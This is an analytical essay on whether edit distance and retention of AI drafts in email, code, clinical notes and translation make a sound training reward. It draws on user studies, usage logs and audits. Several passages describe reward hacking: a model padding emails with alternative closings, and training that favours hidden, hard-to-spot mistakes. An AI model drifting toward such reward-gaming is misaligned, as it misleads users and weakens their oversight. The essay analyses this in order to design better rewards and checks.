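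TER allows for moved text and Levenshtein distance doesn't, yet TER's score is low, probably because it divides the number of edits by the length of the text. A 20-word text and a 400-word text can have the same TER, but the long one takes much longer to edit. On the same Spanish translations, TER against the corrected version correlated at only 0.26 to 0.38 with total editing time, whereas Scarton and colleagues got 0.58 to 0.71 with time per word. The two papers used different types of correlation, which may account for some of the gap. Unnormalised distance is therefore better for estimating the total time users spend editing, and normalised distance is better for comparing time per word.

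Compression distance would be a risky reward. In the table of letters, the distance is no greater when half the draft is deleted than when the draft is left alone. A model trained to minimise this distance could end every email with five alternative closing paragraphs, because the user would probably keep one of them, and deleting the rest would add almost nothing to the distance. The user would still have to read all five. This matters much less for evaluating models, the use Devatine and Abraham propose, because nothing is being optimised against the measure.

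### Useful code that fails its tests

A draft can be useful even if it needs editing. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) describes a function for counting the even and odd digits of a number. It failed its tests only because it couldn't handle negative numbers, and a programmer could fix it by adding a call to `abs`, which removes the minus sign.

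The researchers showed 49 professional programmers short programming problems, each with a solution by one of five language models and a correct reference solution. The programmers rated how useful the model's code would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to turn it into a correct solution similar to the reference. After excluding three participants, the researchers had ratings for 290 pieces of code.

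Of the 77 pieces of code that passed their tests, the programmers rated all but two at least "somewhat useful". But they also rated 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) at least "somewhat useful". A reward based only on tests would score those 90 no higher than nonsense code.

Ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.94 with ratings of effort and at 0.87 with ratings of accuracy. Dibia and colleagues conclude that effort is at least as important as accuracy. The 0.94 may be somewhat inflated, because the same person rated usefulness and effort for the same code, one straight after the other. The effort ratings are also guesses, because nobody edited the code.

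Automatic measures did less well:

| Measure | Correlation with rated usefulness |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 0.62 |
| Similarity to the reference solution | 0.48 |
| The two combined | 0.70 |

Similarity here is 1 minus the ratio of the character-level Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. It also correlated less with rated effort (0.48) than passing the tests did (0.62). This surprised the researchers, since similarity is supposed to measure how much editing the code needs. But they measured the distance to an independent reference, and Scarton and colleagues' results suggest that distance to the programmer's own corrected version would have done considerably better.

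The combined score is

```
score = min(1, passed + similarity)
```

where `passed` is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Code that passes gets full marks, and code that fails gets partial credit for being close to a correct solution.

The exact correlations may not carry over to ordinary use. Dibia and colleagues oversampled problems on which tests and similarity disagreed. These make up about two thirds of their sample, but about 30% of the full set for the largest model. They also tested early models, including versions of Codex, on single functions. The gap between usefulness and correctness may differ for an agent that changes a large project, where finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it.

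### Acceptance, persistence and productivity

Ratings of single drafts don't show whether an assistant helps people over weeks of work. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of such help in GitHub Copilot's usage data. They worked at GitHub and could match 2,047 survey responses to about four weeks of each user's activity. They averaged each person's level of agreement with 12 survey statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot".

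GitHub recorded whether each accepted suggestion was still unchanged after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. It also recorded whether the suggestion was "mostly unchanged", meaning a Levenshtein distance of less than 33%. This is one of the few published cases of a company using edit distance on code that real users kept.

On average, users had left 64% of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds. After 10 minutes, 46% were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged. So users had edited about 30% only lightly by then, and an exact-match rule would count those suggestions as failures.

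| Measure for each user | Correlation with self-reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of those shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of those shown | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those accepted | 0.07 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those accepted | 0.06 |
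| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of those accepted | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate did best, although the researchers had expected persistence to be more informative. They reasoned that a suggestion can be valuable as a template to tinker with, perhaps more so than a correct but obvious line that only saves a few keystrokes.

The choice of divisor matters a great deal in this table. Dividing by suggestions shown, rather than by accepted suggestions, keeps the information about how often users accept them, and "mostly unchanged" then does almost as well as acceptance itself. Cursor's Keep Rate, which starts from all proposed changes, is closer to the measures that divide by suggestions shown. But the share of accepted suggestions that survived 30 seconds didn't significantly improve the researchers' prediction once they knew a user's acceptance rate.

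All these correlations are weak. Even acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the survey scores (0.24²). The correlations also compare users with one another, while a reward compares drafts. Some programmers habitually rework all code, including their own, and may still be happy with Copilot. That would lower the correlation between persistence and satisfaction, even if the suggestions each programmer keeps are better than the ones they delete.

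The outcome was also self-reported, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel more productive without finishing any sooner. They warn against optimising acceptance rate alone, because a company could raise it by splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured productivity by time instead. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as they could. Each participant had either no AI or one of seven models, as autocomplete or in a chat window. Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

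| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Rated helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

The times combine autocomplete and chat. CodeLlama 34B saved far more time than the 7B model, but participants accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. Their comments suggest some reasons. More than half of those who used its autocomplete version said it lacked context, and its chat version took about twice as long to reply as the other two.

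Mozannar and colleagues then checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B persisted more often than those from the 7B model, which matches the task completion times. They note that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting and then delete it, so acceptance alone can mean very little.

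The two studies measured different outcomes, which could explain why they seem to disagree about persistence. In both, acceptance correlated with how helpful people felt the assistant was. In the only study that timed people, persistence correlated with how long they took. If these results held more widely, they would be useful for choosing a reward.

The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on three models and a one-minute persistence window. The time saved was statistically significant for GPT-3.5 but not for CodeLlama 34B, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

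Both studies also used assistants that are now old. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, the average accepted suggestion was about 53 characters long, short enough for a programmer to check at a glance. When an agent edits several files, checking probably takes up much more of the total time, and edit distance doesn't measure checking. So the amount of code kept could be less closely related to time saved for agents than for autocomplete.

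### A small edit can fix a large error

Edit distance is at its worst as a measure of correctness, because the number of words it takes to fix an error has little to do with how much harm the error would cause. Scarton and colleagues give two examples of machine translation:

| Machine translation | What it should say | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" | "Do not buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" | 1 |
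| "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last" | "The battery lasts 6 hours and it can be fully recharged in 30 minutes." | At least 5 |

A customer could understand the clumsy sentence about the battery without any correction. The other sentence reads well, but it is missing a "not", so it recommends a product that the reviewer told people to avoid. Edit distance still scores it as the better translation because it needs only one added word. That score reflects the typing effort of a post-editor who spots the error, but not whether the translation would mislead a customer.

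Way gives an example, originally about BLEU, in which a system translates George Bush's surname as "rhododendron". Correcting that takes one word substitution, as does changing "often" to "frequently".

Edit distance can lead a developer to choose the worse model. Suppose one email model's drafts need six changes of wording on average and never contain a wrong date. A second model's drafts need only four, but one in five has a wrong date, which takes one more edit to fix. The average distances are 6 and 4.2, so the model that gets dates wrong scores better. The second model does save its users some typing, as long as they catch every wrong date.

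### Giving edits different weights

A developer could weight some edits more heavily than others. If correcting a date counts as w edits, the second model's average becomes 4 + 0.2w. This equals the first model's average when w is 10, and at any higher weight the model with correct dates scores better. The hard part is deciding which edits should get a high weight.

Levenshtein distance uses the lowest total weight, so a high weight on one edit has no effect if other edits produce the same text with a lower total. If replacing one date with another has a weight of 10, but deleting any word and inserting any word have a weight of 1 each, the algorithm deletes the old date and inserts the new one for a total of 2. The developer has to raise the weights for deleting and inserting dates too, or find the edits first and weight them afterwards.

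The simplest scheme assigns weights by type of word. Koponen considered whether correcting nouns and verbs takes more effort than correcting small grammatical words, since nouns and verbs carry more of the content. Using the same rule to measure correctness would give "not" a low weight. A developer could add negations, numbers, names and dates to a list of important words, which might catch many of the worst errors in emails. But few lists would include "may", even though changing "we will refund you" to "we may refund you" turns a promise into a possibility.

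Another approach counts related changes as one. Blain and colleagues (2011), cited by Koponen, group edits into "post-edit actions". If a translator makes a noun plural, the article and adjectives may have to change with it, and the whole group counts as a single action. Similarly, renaming a variable would count as one edit, however often the variable occurs. This prevents trivial changes from looking large, but it doesn't make the missing "not" count for more than any other single action.

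Measures of meaning such as BERTScore don't need a list. They are meant to penalize a synonym less than a word with a different meaning. In Devatine and Abraham's experiment, BERTScore tracked editing time less well than Levenshtein distance did, but this doesn't show how well it detects serious errors, because a serious error may take very little time to fix. A more relevant test would check whether the measure separates edits that people have labelled harmless from those they have labelled serious. The test should include sentences that differ only by a "not", since they share nearly all their words.

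A language model could also read each edit and classify it as a correction or a matter of taste. This seems feasible, since language models identified bug-fixing commits about as well as people did in Rahman and colleagues' study, and Jeong and colleagues used a similar method to split edits to medical notes into separate changes. The classifier can use the context, so it is more likely to recognize that "may" matters in a letter about refunds. But its mistakes would become part of the reward. If it regularly classified edits that soften a promise as matters of taste, the reward would do little to discourage overpromising.

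For code, tests can classify edits more objectively. The developer can run the same tests on the draft and on the kept version. If the draft fails a test that the kept version passes, the edit repaired something, even if it changed only one character. If both versions pass every test, the edit was probably about style or about something the tests don't cover. Unlike Dibia and colleagues' combined score, which runs the tests only on the draft, this method tests both versions. It doesn't need a reference solution, but it does need good tests, and many code edits change things that no test checks.

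A heavily weighted distance no longer measures typing effort, whichever method the developer uses. Keeping separate scores for corrections and changes of taste makes more sense than mixing them in one number. Changes of taste could make up a large share of edits, since De Almeida found that only about half of translators' edits were essential. A developer might use the corrections to train the shared model, and the changes of taste only to adjust the prompt for the user who made them.

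## Is an unedited draft good, or merely unread?

Weighting edits only helps with errors that users correct. If a user sends a drafted email unchanged and its date is wrong, the edit distance is zero, however heavily the developer weights dates. The user may have read the draft and missed the mistake, or may never have read it.

When users read fewer drafts, more flawed drafts go unedited. In a made-up example, suppose 20% of an assistant's drafts are flawed, users leave sound drafts alone, and a user who reads a flawed draft fixes it 90% of the time. If users read all of 1,000 drafts, they fix 180 of the 200 flawed ones and leave 820 drafts unedited, of which 20 (2.4%) are flawed. If they read only a random half, they fix 90 and leave 910 unedited, of which 110 (12.1%) are flawed.

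In general, let f be the share of drafts with a flaw, r the share that users read, and c the share of flaws that readers catch. Then

```
share of drafts edited                =  f × r × c

share of unedited drafts with a flaw  =  f × (1 − r × c) / (1 − f × r × c)
```

The log gives the developer only the first quantity, and many combinations of f, r and c produce the same value.

| | Drafts with a flaw | Drafts read | Drafts edited | Flawed, among the unedited |
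|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, careful users | 20% | All | 18% | 2.4% |
| Original model, hurried users | 20% | Half | 9% | 12.1% |
| Better model, careful users | 10% | All | 9% | 1.1% |

A developer who sees editing fall from 18% to 9% can't tell whether the model has improved or users have stopped reading its drafts, because the reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

Rewarding a small edit distance also favours flaws that are hard to see. Suppose another model makes mistakes in 40% of its drafts, but readers catch only 10% of them. Even users who read everything would edit just 4% of its drafts, so it would score better than the original model while being wrong twice as often. Readers are more likely to miss an invented order number that looks real than a misspelt name. Because training makes drafts that attract few edits more probable, it can push a model towards hidden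 mistakes even if the model has no aim to deceive.

The 12.1% figure is based on the assumption that users choose which drafts to read at random, which is probably too pessimistic. If the half they read contains 180 of the 200 flawed drafts, they fix 162 and leave 38 unfixed, and only 4.5% of the unedited drafts are flawed. The share of unedited drafts that are flawed therefore depends heavily on whether users skip drafts that are likely to be fine or skip whatever arrives when they are busy.

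*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) surveyed clinicians who use generative AI for documentation. The clinicians reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. We would expect these answers from people sensibly adjusting to a tool's record, but complacent people might well give the same ones, so the survey couldn't determine whether the clinicians' trust was sensible or complacent.

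### Code that reaches the commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public data on this question for code. The Stanford project collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. The programmers had installed a tool from Entire.io that logs each session, links it to the resulting commit and records which lines the agent wrote.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a pattern Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In 34%, the agent and the programmer both contributed. In the remaining 25%, the programmer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining existing code.

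| | Vibe coding | Both contributed | Programmer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's lines that reached the commit | 65.0% | 55.9% | n/a |
| The same, ignoring lines the agent rewrote itself | 69.9% | 62.6% | n/a |
| New security findings per 1,000 committed lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The agent's retention rate was highest when it wrote nearly all the code. But the code from those sessions had about 3.8 times as many new security findings per line as code that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues write that the higher retention may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny.

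The security findings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns without running it. The researchers ran it before and after each commit and counted the new warnings in the files the commit changed. A warning isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and Semgrep misses problems that match none of its patterns. Vibe-coded projects may also differ in kind from other projects. If people vibe-code more websites than calculation libraries, their code handles more input from strangers and so has more places where a warning could arise.

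A rate of 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines is about one in every 2,100 lines. If programmers had found and deleted every flagged line, the share of code reaching the commit would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A drop that small would be hard to detect in the retention rate, so a trainer who cares about security needs to measure it separately.

Some evidence suggests that vibe coders aren't simply inattentive. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it outright or reporting that something didn't work. This share was much the same in every kind of session. But a person can report that a button does nothing without having opened the code, and a login form that lets an attacker read the database still works normally when its author tries it. Perhaps many of these users test what the program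 does but rarely read its code, which would explain both the frequent objections and the insecure code.

The sample is also limited to programmers who chose to log their sessions in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The survival figures cover the 48% of sessions whose lines the researchers could match clearly to commits.

Sessions where the user discarded everything may also be missing, because the log reaches the public project only with a commit. This could affect the comparison between modes, since a vibe coder who dislikes the result may discard all of it, while someone working alongside the agent keeps the usable parts. If 14% of the agent's output in vibe coding were missing for this reason, and none in the collaborative sessions, the true survival rate for vibe coding would be 55.9% instead of 65.0% (0.86 × 65.0 = 55.9), equal to the collaborative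 rate.

The overall survival rate rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the dataset to 59.4% in the September release. Over the same period, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, and vibe coding became more common. Better agents could have raised the survival rate, but so could a different mix of users or users reading less of the code.

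### Commits without a manual step

Cursor's editor can show the programmer a diff of the agent's changes to accept or reject, but an agent can also commit its changes without this step. Cursor's Developer Habits Report of spring 2026 gives figures for how often users skip the step, but two accounts of those figures disagree.

Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of developers who let agents commit without a manual step went from 10% to around 40% in a month. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the figure is a share of agent-generated changes, and it rose from 7% on 1 January to 36.3% on 16 May. Hyrax's version seems more likely to be right because it gives exact dates and the heading above Gergely's own paragraph also refers to changes. Cursor's overview of the report lists "the shift to automation" among its themes but doesn't give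 the number.

Gergely takes the figure to mean that these developers no longer check the code personally. The count alone doesn't establish this, since a programmer can skip the acceptance step and still read the code later in a pull request, or have a colleague read it. But developers also have more code to read. By Cursor's index, the number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled after the first week of January, and the median pull request more than doubled in size.

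According to a summary of the same report by traeai, a site that aggregates posts about AI, the share of accepted AI code still present after 60 minutes rose from about 76% in early 2026 to about 81%. These figures are second-hand, so the exact values may be wrong. If they are roughly right, retention rose while manual acceptance became less common. Better models would explain both changes, since people have less reason to check a tool that rarely fails. But if people stopped checking for some other reason, such as having too much to read, retention could rise without any improvement in the code.

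Schulz (2025) similarly notes that whether a user accepts an agent's edit depends on both how well it fits what they wanted and their threshold for applying generated code. The post, *The productivity impact of coding agents* on Cursor's blog, describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago that covers tens of thousands of Cursor users.

The same study suggests that a low threshold isn't always careless. More experienced developers accepted agents' code more often, by about 6% of the average rate for each standard deviation of experience. Schulz suggests that these developers may give the agent better context, set it better-defined tasks or feel more able to judge its code. If the last reason is right, some of the highest acceptance rates come from the developers best able to spot faults.

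### What expert readers miss

Doctors are legally and professionally responsible for what they send or file, so we might expect them to read AI drafts more carefully than most users do. Several hospitals have recorded what doctors do with these drafts.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. An AI scribe listened to clinic visits and drafted notes for 31 physicians to correct and approve. The vendor calculated the share of each note that the physician retained as

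```
1 − (words added, substituted or deleted) / (words in the final note)
```

which is 1 minus a normalised distance, with the kept version's length as the divisor. The vendor could supply this for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes entirely unedited. Individual physicians varied enormously, from an average of 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%.

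The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found no quality concerns in 68%, and errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. If physicians edited only faulty drafts, we would expect them to leave around 68% unedited, but they left far fewer. They edited many drafts that probably had nothing seriously wrong with them, so they don't seem to have been generally inattentive.

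But we can't tell from this whether the 143 unedited notes were the sound ones, because the published results report ratings and editing separately and don't give the errors in each unedited note. If the unedited notes were no better than the rated drafts, about eight of them contained a serious error. If the physicians read every draft properly and corrected what was wrong, there might have been none. The physician who changed 1.9% of the words may have had simpler visits, cared less about wording, or read less carefully than the one who changed 69.3%.

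Researchers can measure how many errors readers miss by planting some. The clearest example concerns mammograms rather than written drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each of 50 images looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

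| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were asked to judge the images, so they presumably looked at them. Their results suggest that a person can examine something and still follow a wrong suggestion about it, which psychologists call automation bias. If readers in the earlier example caught only 20% of the flaws, 16.7% of the unedited drafts would be flawed even if users read every one. The experiment's percentages don't carry over to emails, because its simulated system made far more errors than most products would, and choosing a rating isn't the same as correcting a text.

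Readers are much better at catching some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%, close to the 90% in the example. Misheard words are easier to catch because they often make a sentence absurd. The same review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find. Omissions were the most common error in the Davis pilot, affecting 18% of the rated drafts.

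So there is no single catch rate to put into the formula, because it depends on the type of error.

Doctors often don't use drafted replies to patients' messages at all. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, 27 providers used 17.5% of the 7,605 drafts that GPT-4 wrote for them. After the study period, nurses joined, and use rose to 35.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that providers in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

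Providers decide whether a draft is worth using before they edit it. This suggests that they scrutinize drafts, but it also makes the log harder to interpret. If the log includes only the drafts they used, it omits those they rejected at a glance, and the average edit distance makes the model look better than it is. The rate of use can also double because different people are using the model, even if the model hasn't changed.

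### When the draft changes what the user wants to say

Even a user who reads every word of a draft may end up with a different message from the one they would have written alone. The draft pulls the final version towards it, an effect called anchoring.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, studied how six radiation oncologists edited GPT-4's draft replies. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, and an oncologist checked them for realism. Each of the six doctors answered 26 of them, first by writing a reply as they normally would and then by editing a GPT-4 reply until it was clinically acceptable.

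The replies doctors wrote unaided averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The researchers also sorted the content of each reply into ten categories. By this measure, the edited drafts were not detectably different from the originals, but they clearly differed from the unaided replies. Doctors writing unaided more often told the patient to come in or described what they would do next. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and advice on self-care.

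The edit distance for these drafts would vary greatly with the text used for comparison. Cutting an average of 169 words to 34 takes at least 135 word edits, so the drafts were far from what the doctors had wanted to say. The edited versions were only nine words shorter than the drafts on average, so the distance between them may have been small.

Doctors who answered the same question also agreed much more on clinical content when they started from a draft. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors might be adopting the model's assessment of the patient as well as its wording.

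There is a less worrying explanation for part of this. The researchers asked for replies that were acceptable to send, which encourages doctors to leave in anything harmless. The extra advice may even have helped patients, since a 34-word reply doesn't explain much. But the doctors judged that the draft risked severe harm in 7.1% of their 156 assessments, and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or conveyed the urgency badly. Drafts made doctors' replies resemble GPT-4's, which matters a great deal when a draft fails to tell a patient to come in that day.

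Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing their own reply. The doctors in Chen's study, by contrast, thought the draft made them more efficient in 77% of cases.

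The two studies used different drafts and doctors, but anchoring would produce some disagreement between their results. The Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with ones written independently, while the doctors in Chen's study could see the AI draft.

Translation gives cleaner evidence, because professional translators have to attend to each sentence. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compares three versions of the same texts: translations people wrote from scratch, machine translations people corrected, and raw machine output. One of its measures is lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table shows how far the corrected and raw machine translations fell below translation from scratch on this measure.

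| Texts and languages | Corrected machine translation | Raw machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| News, English to German | −1.8% | −3.6% |
| News, Spanish to German | −1.3% | −5.9% |
| Subtitles, English to German | −3.9% | −10.9% |
| Subtitles, English to French | −1.2% | −6.0% |
| News, Chinese to English | −4.8% | −7.0% |

In all six cases, the corrected translations are more varied than the machine output and less varied than translations from scratch, though for Spanish to German the difference from translations from scratch isn't statistically significant. The editors restored between 30% and 81% of the variety that the machine output lacked. Toral attributes the shortfall to machine translation, which tends to use the most frequent wording and so primes editors who see it.

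None of the datasets is ideal. In the first three rows, the translators working from scratch used a Czech original, while the machine translated from another language. Those who translated the subtitles from scratch weren't necessarily professionals. In the first five rows, the editors had instructions to make only light changes, which would keep their versions close to the machine's even without priming. Editors fully revised the Chinese news texts, but the raw output in that row came from a different system than the one whose output they corrected. I would be cautious about any one row, but the same order in all six is harder to explain away.

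Less varied wording doesn't mean more errors. Toral cites studies in which corrected machine translations were at least as accurate as translations from scratch. An editor who accepts a common word where they would have chosen a rarer one has decided that the common word is good enough. The edit distance is zero, so training on it doesn't make the model more likely to choose the rarer word next time.

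Imitating the kept versions might work a little better here. The corrected translations are more varied than the raw ones, so a model that imitated them would move part of the way towards human variety. People would then have better drafts to edit, and the next round of training could go further, much as repeated imitation helps when users only partly improve a draft.

### Finding out whether anyone read it

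Since the kept version can't reveal scrutiny, the developer needs other evidence.

The easiest way to check whether someone read a draft is to measure the time they spent on it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), a study at a non-English-speaking hospital, measured how long clinicians spent reading before they acted and how long they spent writing. Clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of it kept 86% of its words on average and wrote faster, but they read for longer, so the total time was about the same. High retention therefore went with more reading at this hospital, although the reading time may also include the patient's own message.

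A developer could use reading time to discard doubtful examples. At 240 words a minute, a 160-word draft takes 40 seconds to read. If a user sends it after three seconds, the log contains no evidence that the draft was good, and it would be better to leave the example out than to score it as a perfect draft. A long delay is less informative, since the user might have been doing something else. Similarly, scrolling data can show that the end of a long report never appeared on the screen, but not that the user read the part that did.

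The hospital study measured reading time but didn't use it to train a model. Directly rewarding a model for longer reading times would be risky, because it could raise its score by writing sentences that are hard to follow.

Planted errors give a direct estimate of the share of flaws that users catch, which is r × c in the formula. Dividing the share of drafts that users edit by this estimate gives the share that were flawed. This distinguishes the hurried users of the original model from the careful users of the better model, who both edited 9% of drafts in the first table. Hurried users would catch 45% of planted errors, which implies that 9% / 0.45 = 20% of drafts were flawed. Careful users would catch 90%, which implies that 10% were flawed.

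This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the model's own. If the developer plants spelling mistakes while the model mostly invents order numbers, the estimate will be far too optimistic. The developer also has to exclude edits made only for taste. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in an experiment where no patient depended on the answer. In a live product, the software would have to stop a planted error before the user sent it, and people may resent an assistant that deliberately shows them errors. They might also start reading more carefully, which would help them but make the estimate less useful for interpreting older logs.

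It is safer to have a second reader audit a random sample of the drafts that users kept unchanged. In a sample of 200, the auditor would expect to find about five flawed drafts if users read every draft and 24 if they read half, so even a small audit can distinguish the two cases. The auditor will also miss some flaws, and may not know the right answer for an email or a medical note.

The Davis pilot came close to this. Physicians took a median of only 38 seconds to enter a quality rating, though most still rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to. But they rated drafts from their own visits, whether or not they later edited them, so the ratings aren't an independent check of the unedited drafts. Taylor and colleagues also recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, as an early sign of declining vigilance. A rising share could equally mean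 that the scribe has improved, so the developer would have to follow it up with an audit.

Automated checks can audit every code commit. Semgrep did this in SWE-chat and flagged problems that the retention rate didn't reveal. Tests can do the same for behaviour. Baumann and colleagues also checked 100 deletions of agent code by hand to see whether the code survived in some other form, and in 92 cases it didn't. A similar manual review of code that users kept would help determine whether they had read it.

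An audit can improve the reward as well as test it. Suppose it finds that 12% of unedited drafts are flawed and that fixing each one would have taken ten word edits. Unedited drafts then needed an average of 1.2 edits, not the zero that was recorded. Assigning every unedited draft an edit distance of 1.2 would correct the average but wouldn't teach the model which drafts were flawed. To do that, the developer would need enough audited examples to train a model that predicts flaws in the rest.

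Later failures are another check, and here the evidence from real use is more encouraging. In Sarkar's study, companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. According to Schulz, the rate at which they reverted merged pull requests didn't change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. If people had been accepting much worse code without proper review, we might expect both rates to rise. However, the study compared companies that already used Cursor with companies that didn't yet, without random assignment, and it predates the rise in commits without a manual step. Its results also seem to conflict with Xia and Miller's finding that agent-written lines received bug fixes at a higher rate than human-written ones.

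Waiting for later failures to show whether a draft was good is also slow. A bug may surface months later, after the company has replaced the model that wrote it. A developer could still correct the old log by rescoring the draft as a failure, but only once somebody notices the bug. A crash gets reported within days, and a customer who receives the wrong date will probably write back, but a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. So the flaws that users are least likely to catch when they read a draft are often also the last to show up as failures.
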